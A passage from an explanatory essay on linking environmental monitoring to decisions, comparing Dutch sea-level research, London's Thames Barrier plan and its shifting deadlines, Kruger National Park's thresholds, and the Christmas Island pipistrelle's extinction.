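Other effects will come sooner. Pumps will have to take over all drainage to the sea at IJmuiden once the sea has risen about 40 centimetres, and at the Afsluitdijk once it has risen 80 to 100 centimetres. From a rise of 60 centimetres, the storm surge barriers will close more often, which will affect shipping and tidal habitats. The researchers studied fixed amounts of sea-level rise because climate scenarios change every few years. Planners could set triggers by counting back from these physical values, which a pathway map organised by years does not provide.

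They have not yet turned these values into a schedule of decisions. *Advies aan DGWB inzake tijdlijnen Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging*, by the Dutch flood-safety expert network ENW, says the programme's timelines organise knowledge in a valuable way and could become a stronger basis for adaptive decisions. Some preparation has begun. In December 2024 the authorities agreed to update the land reservations for future dike reinforcement, and the government is working on policy to protect sand supplies in the North Sea.

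The six-yearly reassessment of the Delta Programme was still under way when the minister wrote to parliament in June 2026, and it was using the results of the research. This partly supports those who had doubted the need for a Signal Group, since the warning improved the information for a periodic review but did not change the plan between reviews. But a review that began studying faster sea-level rise only in 2026 would not have had six years of research to draw on. If the Group did speed up that research, it made a useful contribution, though a much smaller one than triggering the next action in the plan.

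## London and Kruger National Park: what followed the warnings

The Dutch Signal Group had no trigger values to compare its indicators with, but London's flood planners have a limit of 50 Thames Barrier closures a year on average. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the limit with its partners in 2012 as part of the Thames Estuary 2100 plan. The plan covers the tidal Thames from Teddington in west London to the sea. Walls, embankments and barriers along this stretch protect about 1.4 million people.

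Upstream of the barrier, the river walls are high enough for ordinary tides but not for storm tides. The Environment Agency closes the gates when it forecasts water that would come over those walls. In *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the agency expects that as seas rise, it will also have to close them for a growing number of ordinary high tides. Frequent closures obstruct shipping and leave less time for maintenance, so the barrier might become unreliable if closures exceed the limit. Raising the upstream walls would let the gates stay open for higher tides and reduce the number of closures.

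The barrier is high enough to protect central London against a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year, but the agency expects it to be too low to give this protection from around 2070. London therefore has one tipping point for the upstream walls and a later one for the barrier.

### Two reviews that found little change

The Environment Agency monitors ten indicators: sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the defences, barrier operations, people and property, erosion and deposition, habitat, the social and commercial value of the river, and attitudes to flood risk. It reviews them every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. A review can bring a deadline forward, push it back, or switch the plan to another pathway.

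The first review, in 2016, led to no changes. The Environment Agency's summary of the five-year review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), reported that the sea at Southend had risen by about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the plan had projected, but that the average over 70 years was slower. Peak surges, peak river flows and barrier closures showed no trend. The agency had no data on waves and could not accurately measure the habitat between the tides, but it concluded that all the plan's dates were still appropriate.

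The barrier had closed 50 times in 2013–14, largely because of exceptional river flows. The agency told Carbon Brief that its limit was an average over time, so one such year did not breach it. If the barrier closed five times in each of the other nine years of a decade, the average would be 9.5 closures a year.

The Environment Agency's ten-year monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), still found no statistically significant increase in closures. *Before the flood*, from e-mc2.gr, gives four closures in the 1980s, 35 in the 1990s and 75 in the 2000s, but 44 of those 75 came in two years, 2000–01 and 2002–03. Of the river flows that the agency analysed, 93 percent had increased over 30 years, but it could not rule out chance, and the persistent increases were mostly in low flows, which do not cause floods.

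Sea-level rise had accelerated. It averaged 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but between 1990 and 2018 it averaged 3.6 millimetres a year. The original plan had assumed a rate close to this.

One indicator did fall below its set value. The agency aims to keep at least 98 percent of the fixed defences in their required condition, but the figure had dropped from 98.6 to 97.5 percent. The agency responded by giving its own substandard defences priority for repair and promising to work with the owners of the rest. This was a trigger followed by a response, but the response was ordinary maintenance, for which the agency already had a programme.

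### What moved the deadlines

Two years later the agency changed the plan substantially. The table combines the original deadlines with those in the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and its guidance on the barrier.

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| First raising of downstream walls | 2040 | 2040 |
| First raising of upstream walls | 2065 | 2050 |
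| Decision on the barrier's future | 2050 | 2040 |
| Chosen solution in operation | 2070 | 2070 |
| Second raising of upstream walls | 2100 | 2090 |

The upstream deadline moved because the agency now expected the sea to rise more. It adopted the highest scenario from the UK's 2018 climate projections, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, whereas the 2012 plan had used 90 centimetres by 2100. It also recalculated the present height of ordinary spring tides and got a higher figure, which brings the tipping point closer even if the sea rises no faster than before. The new figure for the present height of storm tides was lower, which on its own would have allowed a later date for the first downstream work.

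A new model then converted these figures into closures. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes how the model simulates many possible futures, with different combinations of tides, surges, river flows and forecasting errors, and counts the closures in each. The model includes the natural tidal cycles that make closures more frequent in some years, which a smooth projection of sea level would miss. Brand and Haigh say its results led to the change from 2065 to 2050. They helped create the model, so they have an interest in its success, but their account is consistent with the agency's records, which show no upward trend in observed closures.

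The agency moved the decision on the barrier earlier for another reason. It had raised its estimate of the lead time from 20 years to 30 because it wanted enough time for planning and approval before construction, and the new solution still had to be working by 2070.

So periodic review and new projections changed the plan, although no signpost had reached a trigger. Monitoring still contributed, since tide gauges supplied the data for the starting levels and showed that the observed rise was comparable to the high scenario. The planners also needed the limit of 50 closures to convert a projected sea level into a deadline for the walls, but they used it as a tipping point in that calculation rather than as a trigger.

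The plan does treat one assumption much as RAND's planners would have recommended. Its projections assume that by 2040 every high-tide forecast will be accurate to within 20 centimetres, which would let the agency avoid many precautionary closures. By 2021 almost all forecasts met that standard. If they do not all meet it by 2040, the agency may have to raise the upstream walls sooner. The planners have therefore specified an indicator, a value, a date and a consequence, though somebody would still have to approve the change of schedule.

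### Repairs, plans and walls still to be raised

The main completed works are repairs and replacements. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary Asset Management (TEAM) 2100 programme*, a programme worth more than £450 million ran from 2015 to March 2025. Engineers replaced worn tracks on the barrier's gates, repaired old river walls at Deptford and renewed sea defences at Canvey Island. The 2012 plan had scheduled this work for the first ten years, regardless of the indicators. The agency says it is still working towards raising the defences.

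Much of what the 2023 update added is further planning. The Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)* called for a roadmap to the barrier decision and an investment strategy by 2025, then a plan for raising the walls and another for securing land by 2030. Owners are to finish the first raising of the upstream walls by 2050.

Those owners are a serious complication because the agency maintains only 12 percent of the fixed defences, or 39 percent by length. In London, an 1879 act lets the agency maintain a wall to a specified level if the owner fails to, and then recover the cost. Elsewhere it has no express power to force owners to maintain their defences. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, reports doubts inside the agency that the upstream work is feasible, because so many landowners would have to take part.

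Keeping several solutions available also takes work. *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management*, by Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2018), lists political support for keeping long-term options open as a benefit of pathways. Four of London's seven options for the barrier have very similar balances of costs and benefits. The agency will need rights to land for all the options until it chooses one, and land in the estuary is in high demand. Its areas of interest for a new barrier cover 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend Reach.

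### If the barrier is needed sooner

The Environment Agency published a summary of its 15-year monitoring review on 6 August 2026, according to the update log of its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) collection. Later that month the Financial Times reported that senior officials thought the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. According to a summary of the story by The Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, the gates were closing more often than expected and could reach 50 closures a year by 2035. A replacement could take up to 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion. Caroline Douglass, the agency's director for flood risk, replied that the agency was assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier.

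Under the published plan, a decision is still due by 2040 and a working solution by 2070. Counting back from the officials' earlier dates gives a much tighter schedule. The dates in the table are inferred from the time allowed between decision and working solution, which was 20 years in the 2012 plan and has been 30 years since 2023.

| Solution needed by | Decision with a 20-year lead time | Decision with a 30-year lead time |
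|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 2030 | 2020 |
| 2060 | 2040 | 2030 |
| 2070 | 2050 | 2040 |

With the current lead time, the decision is due by 2030 at the latest and may already be overdue. How much a late decision matters depends on what has to happen during the 30-year lead time. The agency lists planning and approval, securing the land in time for 2050, detailed design and construction, but gives no year-by-year schedule. The plan's final phase, which includes putting the chosen solution in place, starts in 2050, so roughly the first ten of the 30 years appear to be for preparation.

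Similarly, the original barrier opened 31 years after the North Sea flood of 1953, but construction began only in 1974. Some of the preparation for its successor could therefore be done before an option is chosen. If the agency finished most of that preparation by 2040, a barrier chosen that year might still open by 2060, though not by 2050. If construction alone takes 30 years, early preparation would not be enough to meet either date. The hydrologist Hannah Cloke, quoted in PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?*, would also feel much more comfortable with a decision before 2040.

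The officials' dates may be unreliable. The officials are unnamed, and their agency needs ministers to find a very large sum, more than twice the earlier public estimates of £6–9 billion. By Rosanes's count, the barrier had closed just over 221 times since 1982, or about five times a year, so an average of 50 closures a year by 2035 would be a tenfold increase in less than a decade. The officials may have meant an unusually bad year. The agency also plans to stop closing the barrier for smaller river floods from 2035, which would reduce the number.

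But if they did mean an average, the barrier would reach its limit 15 years before the upstream walls are due to be finished. The officials' concern about wear is also separate from the storm-tide limit used to set the 2070 date. The agency monitored reliability, and in 2021 it still rated the barrier's mechanical and electrical systems highly. Either the outlook worsened quickly or the reliability indicator gave little warning.

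The next full review of the plan is due to start by 2030. A new barrier has a 30-year lead time, so a decision to build one would have to be made by 2030 for it to be ready by 2060. Waiting for the review would use up the time left to decide.

### A threshold that starts an investigation

Managers of South Africa's Kruger National Park specified in advance what should happen when an indicator reached a set limit. *An adaptive system to link science, monitoring and management in practice* (Biggs and Rogers, 2003) describes these "thresholds of potential concern", which are upper and lower limits of acceptable change in an indicator, such as a river's flow or the plants along its banks. When an indicator reaches a threshold, or a model predicts that it will, staff have to assess the cause. Managers then either act or, if the threshold turns out to be wrong, adjust it.

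This procedure makes it harder to ignore a signal and lets people correct a badly chosen threshold. But it guarantees only an assessment. Someone still has to choose an action afterwards, and revising the threshold is easier than restoring a river.

The park's managers also control only part of the problem. The park's main rivers rise outside its boundary and pass farms, plantations, mines and towns before reaching it. South Africa's National Water Act of 1998 reserves some water for ecosystems, so the park has a legal argument for more flow, but other authorities operate the dams and license the users upstream. A park ecologist can report a low flow promptly and correctly but cannot order a release of water. London's planners have a similar difficulty with walls that other people own.

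### The bat that nobody caught in time

The Christmas Island pipistrelle was a bat that lived only on Christmas Island, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean. It was common in the 1980s, but surveys in the 1990s showed that it was declining. Australia had a national recovery plan for it by 2004. Researchers continued to record its calls and map its shrinking range. They suspected introduced predators, ants and disease, but never established why it was disappearing.

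By January 2009 there may have been only 20 bats left, and the one known communal roost held four. The researchers urged the government to capture some for breeding. The government sought advice from an expert group, then on 1 July approved an attempt. When the catching team arrived in August, they found only one bat, which avoided their traps. Its calls were last recorded on 26 August 2009.

In *Acting fast helps avoid extinction*, Martin, Nally and colleagues (2012) argue from this case that monitoring has to be linked to decisions, and that institutions have to be accountable for making them. Their criticism suggests that nobody had agreed on a population size at which capture must begin. If so, the problem was a missing trigger more than an ignored one. The decline was unmistakable well before 2009, so better statistics would not have solved the problem. Starting earlier might not have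 saved the species, because nobody had experience of breeding it in captivity, but the chance would have been better with more bats to catch.

Martin and colleagues contrast the pipistrelle with the orange-bellied parrot, which breeds in Tasmania. In 2010, when monitoring indicated that the parrot could disappear from the wild within a few years, its recovery team quickly took more birds into captivity. The species survives in the wild, supported by releases of captive-bred birds. The comparison favours fast action, but the parrot team already had a captive population, so much of the preparation was done.

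### Deciding on the response beforehand

Lindenmayer, Piggott and Wintle (2013), in *Counting the books while the library burns*, propose that every conservation monitoring programme specify its trigger points and the intervention each one starts. Naming the body responsible would address the accountability problem that Martin and colleagues identified. Such a rule might have required the environment department to begin captive breeding of the bat once surveys found it in less than half its former range. For London, it might require the Environment Agency to submit a costed proposal to ministers once the ten-year average passed 20 closures. Both numbers are invented, and choosing real ones would raise the disagreements seen at Lake IJsselmeer.

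The best evidence from London that such rules work is the barrier's daily operation. When the forecast water level passes a threshold, the agency closes the gates, which it has done more than 221 times. The action is specified, the agency has the authority to take it, and staff and equipment are ready.

Closing the gates is an easy case, though. It costs little compared with a flood, the agency can reopen them after the tide, and an unnecessary closure does limited harm. A £20 billion barrier is irreversible and needs money that the agency does not control. A government is unlikely to promise that sum years ahead based on one indicator. It could more plausibly commit to paying for the design and buying the land when a trigger is reached. These early steps are cheaper and would also shorten the lead time for the remaining decision to build.
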